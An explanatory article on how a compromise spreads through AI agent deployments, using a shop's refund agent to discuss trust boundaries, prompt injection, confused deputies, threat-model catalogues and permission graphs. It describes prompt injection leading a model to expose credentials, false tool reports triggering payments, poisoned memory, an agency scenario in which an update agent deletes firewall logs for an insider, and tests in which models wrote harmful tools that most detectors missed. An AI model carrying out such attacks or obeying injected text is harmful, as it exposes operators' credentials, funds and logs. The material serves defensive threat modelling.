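# How one compromised component can spread through an AI agent deployment

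## The parts of an agent deployment and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, receive the results and choose the next step. A deployment also contains databases, stored passwords, job queues and the programs that connect them. An attacker who takes over one part can often move to others, which security engineers call lateral movement. The blast radius of the first break-in is everything the attacker can then read, change or stop. It depends largely on what the neighbouring parts accept from the compromised one without checking.

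Lists of an agent deployment's parts vary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds the interface between agents and the infrastructure that runs them. Neither separately lists the task queue, a shared list of pending jobs, or the worker processes that pick up those jobs, but deployment guides do. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes its Agent Server as API servers that receive requests and queue workers that run the agent's code, all attached to the same database. The cloud host Railway's *Deploy an AI Agent with Async Workers* recommends much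 the same layout.

### A refund request, part by part

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop to ask for a $40 refund on a kettle that arrived broken. The shop's web server checks the customer's password. This check happens at a trust boundary, which is a point where requests pass between parts with different levels of trust and so need checking. Up to this point, the customer is acting under their own identity.

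The request then goes to the orchestrator, the program that splits work into tasks, assigns them and decides what happens next. (The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, is the "harness", the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls.) The orchestrator runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. After this point the customer's name is a field in a record, and the orchestrator doesn't check that the web server filled it in correctly. It assembles the model's input from the shop's refund rules, the customer's message, the order history and any notes from earlier conversations.

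The model has no account of its own. It returns text, in this case a proposal to call the refund tool for this order and this amount. The orchestrator acts on the proposal without checking whether it follows from the shop's rules or from some other passage in the input. It can compare the amount with the order first only if a developer wrote that check.

Next the orchestrator, still under its service account, puts a refund job on the task queue. Celery is a common open-source task queue for Python programs. According to its *Security* documentation, workers by default trust that nobody has tampered with the data they get from the broker, the program that holds the queue. Developers can switch on message signing, in which the sender signs each job with a private key and the worker verifies the signature. Signing proves where a job came from, but not that the sender had good reason to send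 it. The documentation also warns that securing the broker is pointless if an attacker can send arbitrary messages through a legitimate client.

When a worker picks up the job, the acting identity changes again, to the worker's service account. By default, a Celery task has all the permissions of the worker that runs it and the same network access as the worker's machine. The refund job therefore runs with the permissions the worker needs for its most demanding job. In LangChain's server, the queue comes earlier. The API server queues the whole request, and the worker runs both the orchestration and the model calls. Each worker handles up to ten such runs at once by default, so one process may be serving ten customers.

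The worker starts the refund tool inside a container, a packaged process with its own file system and network settings. The tool calls the payment company with the shop's key. The payment company sees a valid request from the shop but cannot see the customer, the model or the queue. When the tool reports success, its report is added to the model's input. Chu notes that tool outputs in the model's input typically have no label showing how far to trust them.

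The tool also uses a database account to mark the order as refunded in the shop's database. The database checks that this account may write to the orders table, and whoever reads the row later, such as an accountant or another agent, takes it as fact. Finally, the orchestrator saves a note to memory, which is the information that an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. The note might record that the customer prefers refunds to replacements. In LangChain's default arrangement, the note goes into the same PostgreSQL database as the run records and the checkpoints, which are snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume. Unless the operator restricts the accounts further, a process with the password to that database can alter past notes and the saved state of unfinished runs.

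### Why the parts form one trust zone

After the login, no component in this example checked again whether the customer was entitled to the money. Components that accept one another's requests or data with little or no further checking form a trust zone, and here the zone covers nearly the whole deployment. Convenience is much of the reason the zone is so large. Anthropic first put every component of its hosted agents into a single container, and says this let the agent edit files directly and left its engineers no boundaries between services to design.

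One database login shared by twenty workers is easier to set up than twenty separate logins. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal the keys agents use to identify themselves if those keys never change, are shared across agents or are poorly protected. A thief who holds a shared key can act as any agent that uses it, and nobody can tell from the logs which one the thief was imitating. The Directorate's guidance recommends that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys.

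A compromise can also spread through the internal network, because many organisations trust any connection that comes from inside it. A worker that can reach the payment tool can often reach the payroll system too. Agents add to the pressure to widen access, because they are more useful when they can reach more systems. When customers wanted Anthropic's early hosted agents to work inside their private clouds, they had to join their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves, because the harness was designed on the assumption that every resource sat beside it.

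A deployment may also check an agent's permissions only at start-up, not at each call. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an attacker can then exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) had already argued against this practice in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called for a check on every access to every object, and advised scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

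Better passwords and stricter networks would fix much of this, but they would leave one weakness in the model's input. The model receives the refund rules, which are instructions, and the customer's message, which is data, as a single run of text. Prompt injection is text in that input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its operator or user. The attacker can type this text to the agent (direct injection) or leave it somewhere the agent will later read, such as a web page or a CV (indirect injection).

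Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. They largely solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from content. Training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes an attack harder but doesn't create a boundary.

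Chu describes the same weakness as an inverted ranking. In principle, an agent should follow its developer first, then the operator, then the user, and give the least weight to whatever it finds in its surroundings. But Chu says most implementations treat text from the surroundings as highly trustworthy, and attributes every attack on tools in the survey's 116 papers to this inversion. This strong claim is based on one author's classification, which no second reader checked, though it agrees with the National Cyber Security Centre's explanation of the mechanism.

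### What a container separates

Operators often rely on containers to isolate an agent's tools. A container gives a process its own view of the files and its own network settings, so a faulty refund tool cannot simply open the files of the program next to it. But containers share the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, and a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape its container. For this reason, some operators prefer virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

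A container's more ordinary limits depend on what the operator puts inside it and connects to it. In Anthropic's single-container design, code written by the model ran in the same container as credentials. To expose those credentials, a prompt injection only had to make the model read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists keeping code and credentials together as one drawback of running an agent in a single container.

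The company responded by splitting the deployment into a session (a log of everything that happened), a harness and a sandbox where the model's code runs, and by keeping the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For many tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. An attacker in the sandbox then has no token to steal, but can presumably still ask the proxy for anything the session allows, so other controls are needed to prevent that misuse.

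The change also cut the median wait for the first piece of a response by about 60 percent, according to Anthropic, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the result suggests that boundaries don't always slow a system down.

A container does not limit outbound connections unless someone configures it to. Celery's documentation recommends firewall rules on outbound traffic for workers on an internal network. A container also does not separate customers whose jobs share one worker, or check whether the text that leaves it is true.

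### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security describe what goes wrong when a trusted part has too much authority or uses it for the wrong person. The first is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated as the rule that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Under this rule, the refund worker could refund orders up to some amount but could not read payroll.

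A confused deputy is a program led to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine to run, kept statistics in a file in its home directory, and the engineers had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

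Hardy refused to blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the compiler was given its licence. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A narrower licence would have helped, since the compiler needed to write only one file but could write to the whole directory. But a user could still have named that one file, the statistics file, as the output file. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't prevent it from using the wrong authority.

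Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, which they could do only if they held one themselves. The refund worker is in the same position as the original compiler, because it acts on a customer's request with the shop's payment key. In a capability design, the job would include a ticket for one refund on one order, and the worker would not need a general key.

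Even that does not fully protect a deployment that uses a language model. The compiler did as its code directed, but a model may mistake whose instructions it is processing and use a valid ticket to issue a refund nobody should have approved. For this reason, David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the harm rather than hope to prevent the mistake. He passes on a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the shop's agent from issuing refunds while it reads a customer's message, since customers cannot refund themselves. A fixed check or a member of staff would have to approve the payment.

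### Spread through access and spread through content

A compromise can spread from one component to another through access or through content. In spread through access, the attacker uses one component's network connections, files or credentials to reach another. For instance, an intruder who can run code in the refund tool's container finds the database password there and logs in to the orders database. In spread through content, a component passes on altered data that another component treats as fact or instruction. For instance, an attacker who controls the courier's tracking service might make it report that the customer sent the kettle back. The agent accepts the report as true and the worker pays the refund, even though every login is genuine and no password has leaked.

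Some writers use one term for both kinds of spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines a "cross-layer cascade" as a failure that begins in one layer of a system and propagates to others. Its examples include a poisoned document that leads to an action and a compromised software build that leads to a breach. But the two kinds of spread need different defenses. Moving the database password out of the container would have stopped the intruder but not the false tracking report. Comparing the report with the warehouse's own records would have shown that it was false, but this check wouldn't stop someone who can log in and edit those records.

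Chu proves a formal version of this point: a control that reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack whose harmful material stays entirely in another. The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share no data, so it is little evidence of how often real controls fail. Real attacks also cross layers and may change how they spread as they do. For example, an intruder who logs in to the database with a stolen password can alter a note in memory, and the agent will read the note as fact in a later session, even after the shop has changed the password.

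## Threat models and the reach of a compromised part

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, and how far an attacker could get from each starting point. Security teams try to write one before a system goes live, while it is still easy to move a password or remove a connection. The shop's refund agent is small enough to show all four steps of the work.

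### From a list of assets to a map of reach

The team begins by listing the assets, meaning anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would do harm. The shop's list would include the payment key, customers' addresses, the orders table and the notes in memory. The team must also state which properties of each asset to protect, because the same asset can fail in different ways. The payment key must stay secret, while the orders table must stay both secret and correct, since the shop pays refunds based on it.

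Next, the team draws the data flows, with an arrow for every route from one part to another. Beside each arrow it notes which account the sender uses and what the receiver does with the data. Arrows run from the courier's tracking service to the refund tool, from the tool to the orchestrator, and from the orchestrator to memory. The easiest routes to forget are those nobody designed, such as the one from a worker to payroll over the internal network.

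The team then marks the trust boundaries by asking what the receiver at each arrow checks before it acts. At the shop, the main boundary is at the login, and nearly everything behind it is in one trust zone.

Finally, the team picks one part, assumes that an attacker controls it, and lists what the attacker could read, change or stop from there. The team then does the same for each part on the list until the list stops growing. The finished list is the blast radius of the first part.

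The answer depends on what the team assumes about the attacker. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on systems with several agents, say that a threat model must state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as the party and the property it is meant to protect. They distinguish four positions:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the deployment, such as the courier's tracking service.
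- A user-level attacker works through an ordinary account, as a dishonest customer would.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator or the store that holds their state.

What an attacker can do depends on which component they compromise, how much control they have over it, and how long they keep that control. An attacker who can change only the text that the refund tool returns has to spread through content, while one who can run code in the tool's container can also spread through access. An attacker who loses control when the container restarts has much less time.

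Yang and colleagues add that the damage depends on both how many agents an attacker can reach and what those agents are authorized to do. Reaching five agents that only write sales reports may do less damage than reaching the one agent that holds the payment key.

### Five categories of risk

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sorted the risks of AI agents into five categories, each with an invented scenario.

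*Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone else takes over its identity. *Design and configuration risks* include unvetted outside components, permissions that the system checks only at start-up, and weak separation between agents' environments.

*Behaviour risks* cover agents that act in ways their developers did not intend or that attackers exploit. In the agencies' example, an update agent has wide write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from outside the privileged IT group.

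*Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies' example starts with a small orchestration flaw rather than an attacker. The flaw makes agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. Only then an agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent.

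*Accountability risks* arise when several agents contribute to an action and scattered logs make it hard to tell which one caused an error. These risks can give an attacker more time, though not new access.

The categories overlap. The update agent, for instance, misbehaved partly because it had too much privilege. This overlap makes it hard to assign an incident to a single category, but it reflects how attacks develop, since a long attack path usually needs several kinds of weakness. The agencies also recommend controls for each stage of a deployment's life, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

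### The procurement agent

In the scenario for privilege risks, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. An attacker starts in a low-risk tool and ends up changing contracts and approving payments.

The organisation creates most of the conditions the attack needs before the attacker arrives. To reduce friction, it gives the procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs.

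The attacker then compromises the low-risk tool, though the agencies don't specify how. The tool is a useful place to start because the "low-risk" label is based only on the tool's own job, without regard to what the agent using it can do. A currency converter, for example, looks harmless on its own but becomes a risk when its output goes to an agent that can approve payments.

Next, the attacker gains use of the agent's privileges. The agencies say the attacker inherits them, and also describe crafted requests that turn the agent into a confused deputy. These could be two different routes. If the tool runs under the agent's account, the attacker can use that shared credential directly. If the tool has no credential, the attacker must get the model to treat the tool's output as an instruction, which is possible when there is no boundary between instructions and data. Giving the tool a separate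 account would close the first route but not the second.

The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments because the agent's permissions cover both. If the agent could only propose payments, the attacker would still need to get past whoever approves them.

The damage then spreads further because other agents implicitly trust what the procurement agent does. It also lasts longer, but only if the logs record which account acted and not where the request came from, because the activity then looks like a trusted agent using permissions it really has.

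### The support-ticket agent

In the scenario for design and configuration risks, an agent sorts customer-support tickets and calls internal tools to look up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, which makes the component worth attacking.

Once an attacker has compromised the component, the agent can call sensitive account-management functions on the attacker's behalf. The attack depends on a stale permission left over from start-up. A new check at each request would help only if it tested whether this customer's ticket justifies this change, because the ticket agent may well have general permission to change accounts.

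The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and uses them to reach data and manipulate payments. This step depends on poor segmentation, meaning the organisation has not separated its agents well enough to stop a compromise spreading between them.

Fixing only one of these conditions would still allow some of the damage. If the system properly checked each request but had no segmentation, the attacker could not change accounts through the ticket agent but could still try to reach the billing agent. Segmentation would make billing and refunds harder to reach, but customers' accounts would stay exposed if permissions were still stale.

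### A list of threats and a map of boundaries

The agencies advise operators to use current catalogues when tracing attack paths, because a team working unaided will find only the paths it can imagine. They name MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the generative AI project at OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security.

OWASP released a list for agents in December 2025. The ten entries, as Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name them, are:

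1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure inter-agent communication
8. cascading failures
9. human-agent trust exploitation
10. rogue agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe cascading failures as false signals that pass through automated pipelines with escalating impact. Most of their other entries describe how an attack starts or what it abuses, whereas this one describes what may follow. A poisoned memory or a forged message between agents could equally set off a cascade, so a team that files an attack under "cascading failures" still has to record where it began.

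The announcement presents the ten entries as lessons from experience rather than theory. It gives a named example for six of them, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, but none for cascading failures, so it doesn't show how often these happen outside laboratories.

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by location instead. It places five boundaries around and within an agent system. The examples in the table apply these boundaries to the shop.

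| Boundary | What should not happen there | A failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's text gains control of the agent | A customer's message overrides the refund rules |
| Agent–tool | A tool's description or output takes over the agent's decisions | The tracking service returns a false report that triggers a refund |
| Agent–execution | A model's decision becomes an action without a check | The worker pays an amount that nobody compared with the order |
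| Agent–agent | One agent's message becomes an unchecked command to another | A sales agent's message raises the refund limit |
| System–environment | Outside content or stored memory acts as a command | A web page that the agent reads tells it to approve a claim |

For each boundary, Jing and colleagues imagine a contract that sets out how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass. A transfer violates the boundary only when it exceeds the contract. They treat the earliest violated boundary as primary and any later ones as propagation. So the courier's false report violates the agent–tool boundary first, and the unjustified payment that follows is propagation across the agent–execution boundary.

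The survey therefore has no separate class for cascades. A cascade is the rest of the sequence after the first violation, so anyone recording an attack has to state where it started and where it went. This is more useful for studying spread than OWASP's eighth entry. But OWASP's list includes problems that don't clearly fit any of the five boundaries, such as an operator who approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounded convincing.

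The boundaries can also be hard to tell apart. Jing and colleagues assign a poisoned web page to the system–environment boundary and malicious API output to the agent–tool boundary, though the same tool might fetch both. They acknowledge that this takes judgement, so two teams could classify the same attack differently. They also found less systematic research on spread across boundaries than on attacks by users or through outside content.

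### What sixteen frameworks cover

The agencies that recommend these catalogues also warn that the catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents, because MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's earlier list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in the models themselves.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure such gaps in March, two months before the agencies' guidance came out. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, they scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. They counted a threat as covered if it scored at least 2.

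OWASP's agent guidance, a set of documents that includes the Top 10, covered the most, at 65.3 percent of the 193 threats. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI and a framework called ATFAA-SHIELD tied at 62.2 percent. MITRE ATLAS covered 52.8 percent, and the lowest-ranked framework, from the Defense Department's innovation unit, covered 6.2 percent. Much of this coverage is thin, and even OWASP's guidance had a direct remedy for only 28 threats.

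Non-determinism, where an agent may act differently on the same input, was the weakest category, with an average score of 1.23 across all the frameworks. Data leakage came next at 1.34, followed by trust exploitation at 1.37. Trust exploitation is the category most closely related to the spread of a compromise between agents, and MITRE ATLAS had the highest average in it, at 2.09. A team that consulted only the framework with the highest overall score could miss the better source on this subject.

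Five items scored 1 or lower in every framework. Three concern specialised planning methods that some agents use, and a fourth concerns exploiting efficiency measures and resource limits. The fifth is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, so its low scores are not very informative.

The paper's abstract says no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, but the results contradict this. OWASP's guidance averages 2.16 over the 19 threats to identity and provenance. Since no threat can score more than 3, at least 11 of the 19 must have scored 2 or 3.

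A larger problem is that the list of threats came from a generative model. Nguyen and colleagues had the model produce about 1,700 candidate threats from technical descriptions of agent systems. A certified practitioner reviewed them, and the team organised the results into the 193 items. They describe these as plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities or attacks that anyone has seen. The 65.3 percent figure is a share of this list, in which obscure and common threats count equally, so it does not mean that a company following OWASP's guidance would stop two attacks in three.

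### Blast radius as reachability

The reach of a compromised part depends on the particular deployment, so a catalogue can only suggest where to look. A permission graph shows that reach for a given deployment. Each point in the graph is a part or a resource, and an arrow from A to B means that A has permission to act on B. The blast radius of A is everything reachable from A by following a chain of arrows.

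*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends this definition to chains in which one agent delegates work to another. Each resource *r* carries a score between 0 and 1 for the damage that its misuse could do, and each agent *p* has a limited damage budget. The maximal blast radius is

BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ the budget that p has left }

Here S(p) is the agent's scope and R(S(p)) is the set of resources within that scope. The formula keeps only resources whose damage score fits within the remaining budget.

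Suppose the refund agent has 0.3 left in its budget. Refunding an order scores 0.2, editing a customer's record scores 0.25 and closing an account scores 0.9. An attacker who controls the agent could not close the account. They could refund the order or edit the record, but not both, because the two actions together score 0.45.

The paper proves that the blast radius never grows as work passes down the chain. Each agent's scope lies within its parent's, and its remaining budget is no larger, so it can reach nothing that its parent couldn't. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent is confined to that sub-agent's scope and budget. This guarantee holds only if software enforces the narrowing at every step, and the limit is useful only if someone has chosen sensible damage scores.

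The formula also counts only the resources that the sub-agent is permitted to access. If the sub-agent sends its parent a false report, the parent may act on it with its own wider permissions. The resulting damage then falls outside the sub-agent's calculated blast radius, even though the compromise began in the sub-agent.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by keeping two graphs. One shows authority, which passes from parent agents to their children. The other shows data, which crosses between branches whenever one agent reads what another has written. The paper notes that a faulty output can spread without any later agent exceeding its permissions. In its smart-home test, a planning agent supplied a corrupted schedule. A household assistant read it and then sent faulty commands to a lamp it was entitled to control, so a graph of permissions alone would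 show nothing wrong at any step.

### An illustration with eight parts

In this hypothetical example, the shop's deployment has eight parts: the web server, the orchestrator, the model service, the task queue, the worker, the refund tool's container, the orders database and the memory store. If they all share a single zone, each part can open a connection to the seven others, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 directed connections. An attacker in the refund tool's container can therefore contact every other part.

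The shop then divides the parts into three zones and, to begin with, blocks every connection between them.

| Zone | Parts | Directed connections inside |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Worker, tool container | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Control | Web server, orchestrator, model service | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Storage | Task queue, orders database, memory store | 3 × 2 = 6 |

Only 14 connections remain, and the container can contact only the worker. But with the zones sealed off from one another, the shop cannot process a refund. The developers therefore permit six hand-offs:

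- The orchestrator puts jobs on the queue.
- The queue delivers jobs to the worker.
- The worker writes results to the orders database.
- The orchestrator reads results from the orders database.
- The orchestrator saves notes to memory.
- The orchestrator reads notes back from memory.

Suppose the compromised container falsely reports that a customer has returned a kettle. The worker accepts the report and writes "returned" in the orders database. The orchestrator reads the entry and passes it to the model, which proposes a refund. The orchestrator then puts a payment job on the queue, has the web server confirm the refund to the customer, and saves a note in memory about the return.

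The false report has now affected all seven other parts, although the container could contact only one of them. Every message followed a permitted route, and no part used a stolen password. This is the worst case because it assumes that each part accepts what it receives and passes it on.

The zones have still reduced the attacker's power. In the original layout, an attacker with the database password could log in from the container and change any order. In the new one, an attacker confined to the container can lie only about the jobs the worker sends there. If a flaw in the worker lets the attacker take it over, the attacker also gains its connection to the database. The figure of one therefore includes only the parts within immediate reach, not the whole blast radius.

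### Minimal cut sets

Once a team has a graph, it can look for a cut set, which is a group of links whose removal breaks every path from a chosen start to a chosen target. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its links would reopen a path.

Suppose the shop wants to keep the container's false reports out of the memory store. Every path from the container to the store passes through the link from the worker to the orders database, so that link is a minimal cut set by itself. The three links into the memory store, from the database, the queue and the orchestrator, form another. All three must be cut, because a false report could reach memory through any one left in place.

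A minimal cut set may therefore contain more links than another cut set, and removing fewer links can disrupt the shop more. Removing the worker's link to the database would stop the shop from recording refunds. Removing the three links into memory would leave refunds working but stop the agent from saving new notes. The shop could instead add a check to a link, such as the comparison with the warehouse's records, but false reports that the check misses would still get through.

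Cut sets can consist of controls as well as links. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses them to find combinations of defences that block every route by which a dormant malicious instruction could reach many agents. Scanning a model before release is not enough on its own, because someone could plant the instruction in an agent's memory afterwards.

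Zhan and colleagues' software calculates a cut while the agents are running. After an alert, it searches for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the affected agents from the actions that operators want to protect. It measures disruption mainly by how much healthy work each restriction would interrupt, and it ignores any restriction predicted to take effect too late to stop the action.

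In the smart-home test, the least disruptive cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to command the lamp. This blocked the faulty lamp commands after the alert and let the assistant keep answering questions. But when the alert came late, about 33 answers per run still drew on the corrupted schedule, because a cut protects only the targets people choose, and the researchers had chosen device commands but not replies.

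### What a threat model cannot show

A threat model's main limitation is that it cannot show how likely an attack is. In a plain permission graph, an arrow means only that a step is possible, so a step that anyone with a stolen password could take looks the same as one that requires an unknown flaw in the operating system.

A team could attach a probability to each link, but reliable numbers are hard to find because researchers have measured how often attacks spread between agents only in particular laboratory systems, and those rates may not carry over to another deployment. Suppose three experiments each measured a different step of a three-step path and found that it succeeds half the time. Multiplying these rates gives 12.5 percent, but that is correct only if the steps are independent and the deployment resembles all three laboratories. If the same weakness decides the outcome of every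 step, the real chance of completing the path could be close to 50 percent.

Matsuoka's rule for such cases is that evidence for one step supports only that step. A path assembled from separately demonstrated steps remains hypothetical until somebody observes an attack that follows the whole path. The rule also applies to the agencies' procurement and support-ticket scenarios, which explain how one weakness could lead to the next but are not evidence that attackers have followed either path.

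A permission graph also leaves out purpose. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of an agent with permission to read email. It might use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and the graph would have the same arrow in both cases.

A team also cannot fill this gap by predicting everything an agent will do. Shi and colleagues prove that no general method can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt an action outside its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates a computer program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if the program stops. A method that could decide this for every agent would also solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program stops, which no general method can do.

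The proof concerns arbitrary agents with the power of a general-purpose computer, so it does not rule out guarantees about a particular, simpler agent. It also limits prediction rather than enforcement, since an operating system can refuse a forbidden deletion without having foreseen the attempt. This is a good reason to build a threat model around what an agent can reach and to assume little about what it will choose to do.

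A threat model can also go out of date while the system is running. Yang and colleagues point out that deployments may create new agents, reroute messages, and delegate or revoke authority during a job. Many of the experiments they reviewed hold these fixed. They argue that a threat model should track these changes as well as describe the starting state.

The six agencies add that examining components one at a time is not enough, because many risks come from interactions between them. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. It starts with the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to the commands, or missing commands, that could cause those losses as components interact.

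A team cannot trace a path through a connection it does not know about. For example, a diagram of what Tymshare's engineers intended their compiler to do would have had no arrow to the billing file.

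## Experiments on compromised tools and their containers

A tool usually runs with the permissions of the agent that calls it, so an agent's permission graph often has arrows that its developers didn't intend. Anyone who controls such a tool immediately has access to everything the agent can reach. In 2026, several research groups tested how much harm this allows, and their results also suggest how much would remain if each tool had its own container.

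### What a tool inherits

When one program starts another under the same account, the operating system gives the new program the same access to files and the network. An agent that starts a tool this way shares its access with the tool, even if nobody decided that the tool needs it. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that an agent's file system often holds its memory, its reference documents, and the user's passwords and API keys (the codes programs use to log in to other services). A currency converter that runs under the agent's account can therefore read the payment company's key.

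The tool normally receives only the input the agent passes to it, not the user's request or the results of earlier tool calls.

A tool with its own container and identity starts with much less access. The table compares the two arrangements for the shop's refund tool.

| Resource | Tool shares the agent's permissions | Tool has its own container and identity |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the agent's account can open | Only the folders the operator connects |
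| Stored credentials | Every key in the agent's files | Only the tool's own key, ideally limited to refunds |
| Memory | Can read and rewrite the agent's notes | No access unless the tool's account has it |
| Outbound network | Any address the agent can reach | Only permitted addresses, if the operator has set limits |
| Input for the current job | Can read it | Can read it |

Even a well-contained refund tool can copy the customer's name and order number, because it needs them to do its job.

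File and network limits work best together. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a sandbox that enforces both on the commands the agent runs. A tool that can read a key but cannot reach the internet cannot send the key out directly. It could still put the key in its output, and the agent might then pass it on.

Operators don't always use the protection they have. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can connect to email, chat and payment accounts. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and the agent's commands run directly on the host computer without asking the owner. OpenClaw's developers say this default is intentional because they assume a single trusted owner. The container that owners can switch on has no network access, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights,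 but it doesn't cover plugins. According to *Tool and agent permissions*, plugins run inside the Gateway, the main process that holds the credentials, so owners should treat them as trusted code.

### Harmful tools written by language models

Hu and colleagues assume the attacker is a developer who uploads a harmful tool to a public marketplace. The attacker knows the standard format for tools, but not which agent will run the tool or what the agent's user will ask for. The attack succeeds only if a user installs the tool, the model selects it, and its code does the harm. Earlier research had focused on installation and selection, so the team tested the code.

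The researchers defined 13 harmful behaviours, such as copying files to a remote server, deleting records and slowing the agent down. Coding models then wrote 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in total. A checking program ran each tool in a test environment with fake files, keys and servers. If a tool failed, or was too similar to an earlier one, the model had to try again.

The main tests used three open-weight models whose safety training other people had weakened or removed. The researchers repeated the tests with the original versions and with four commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. All the accepted tools worked with every model.

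This 100 percent success rate is partly a product of the method, because the checking program had already rejected the tools that failed. The rates without the checker are more informative about the models, and ranged from 2 to 100 percent depending on the model and the behaviour. Safety training made little difference once the checker was in use, raising the average number of attempts per accepted tool only from 2.5 to 2.9.

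Hu and colleagues also inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all 130 did their advertised job while carrying out the harmful behaviour.

As defined, seven of the 13 behaviours need the agent's files, credentials or databases. They include stealing keys, adding false records to memory and encrypting files. A container without access to those resources would stop all seven, although the team did not compare shared permissions with restricted ones.

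Two other attacks, sending the tool's own input to a remote server and downloading a program, need little more than an outbound connection. Saving the input to a local file needs only a writable directory. The last three overload the processor, overload the graphics chip or delay the tool's reply, so an operator would need limits on computing power and running time to stop them.

### What the detectors missed

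Hu and colleagues then tried six detectors on the harmful tools and on 1,147 repositories of harmless ones. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep search code for risky patterns, and the other three use language models to examine agent tools in particular. A combined scanner raised an alarm if any of the six did. The table gives averages over the 13 behaviours and over all the harmless repositories.

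| Detector | Missed: purpose-built tools | Missed: real tools with harmful code added | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

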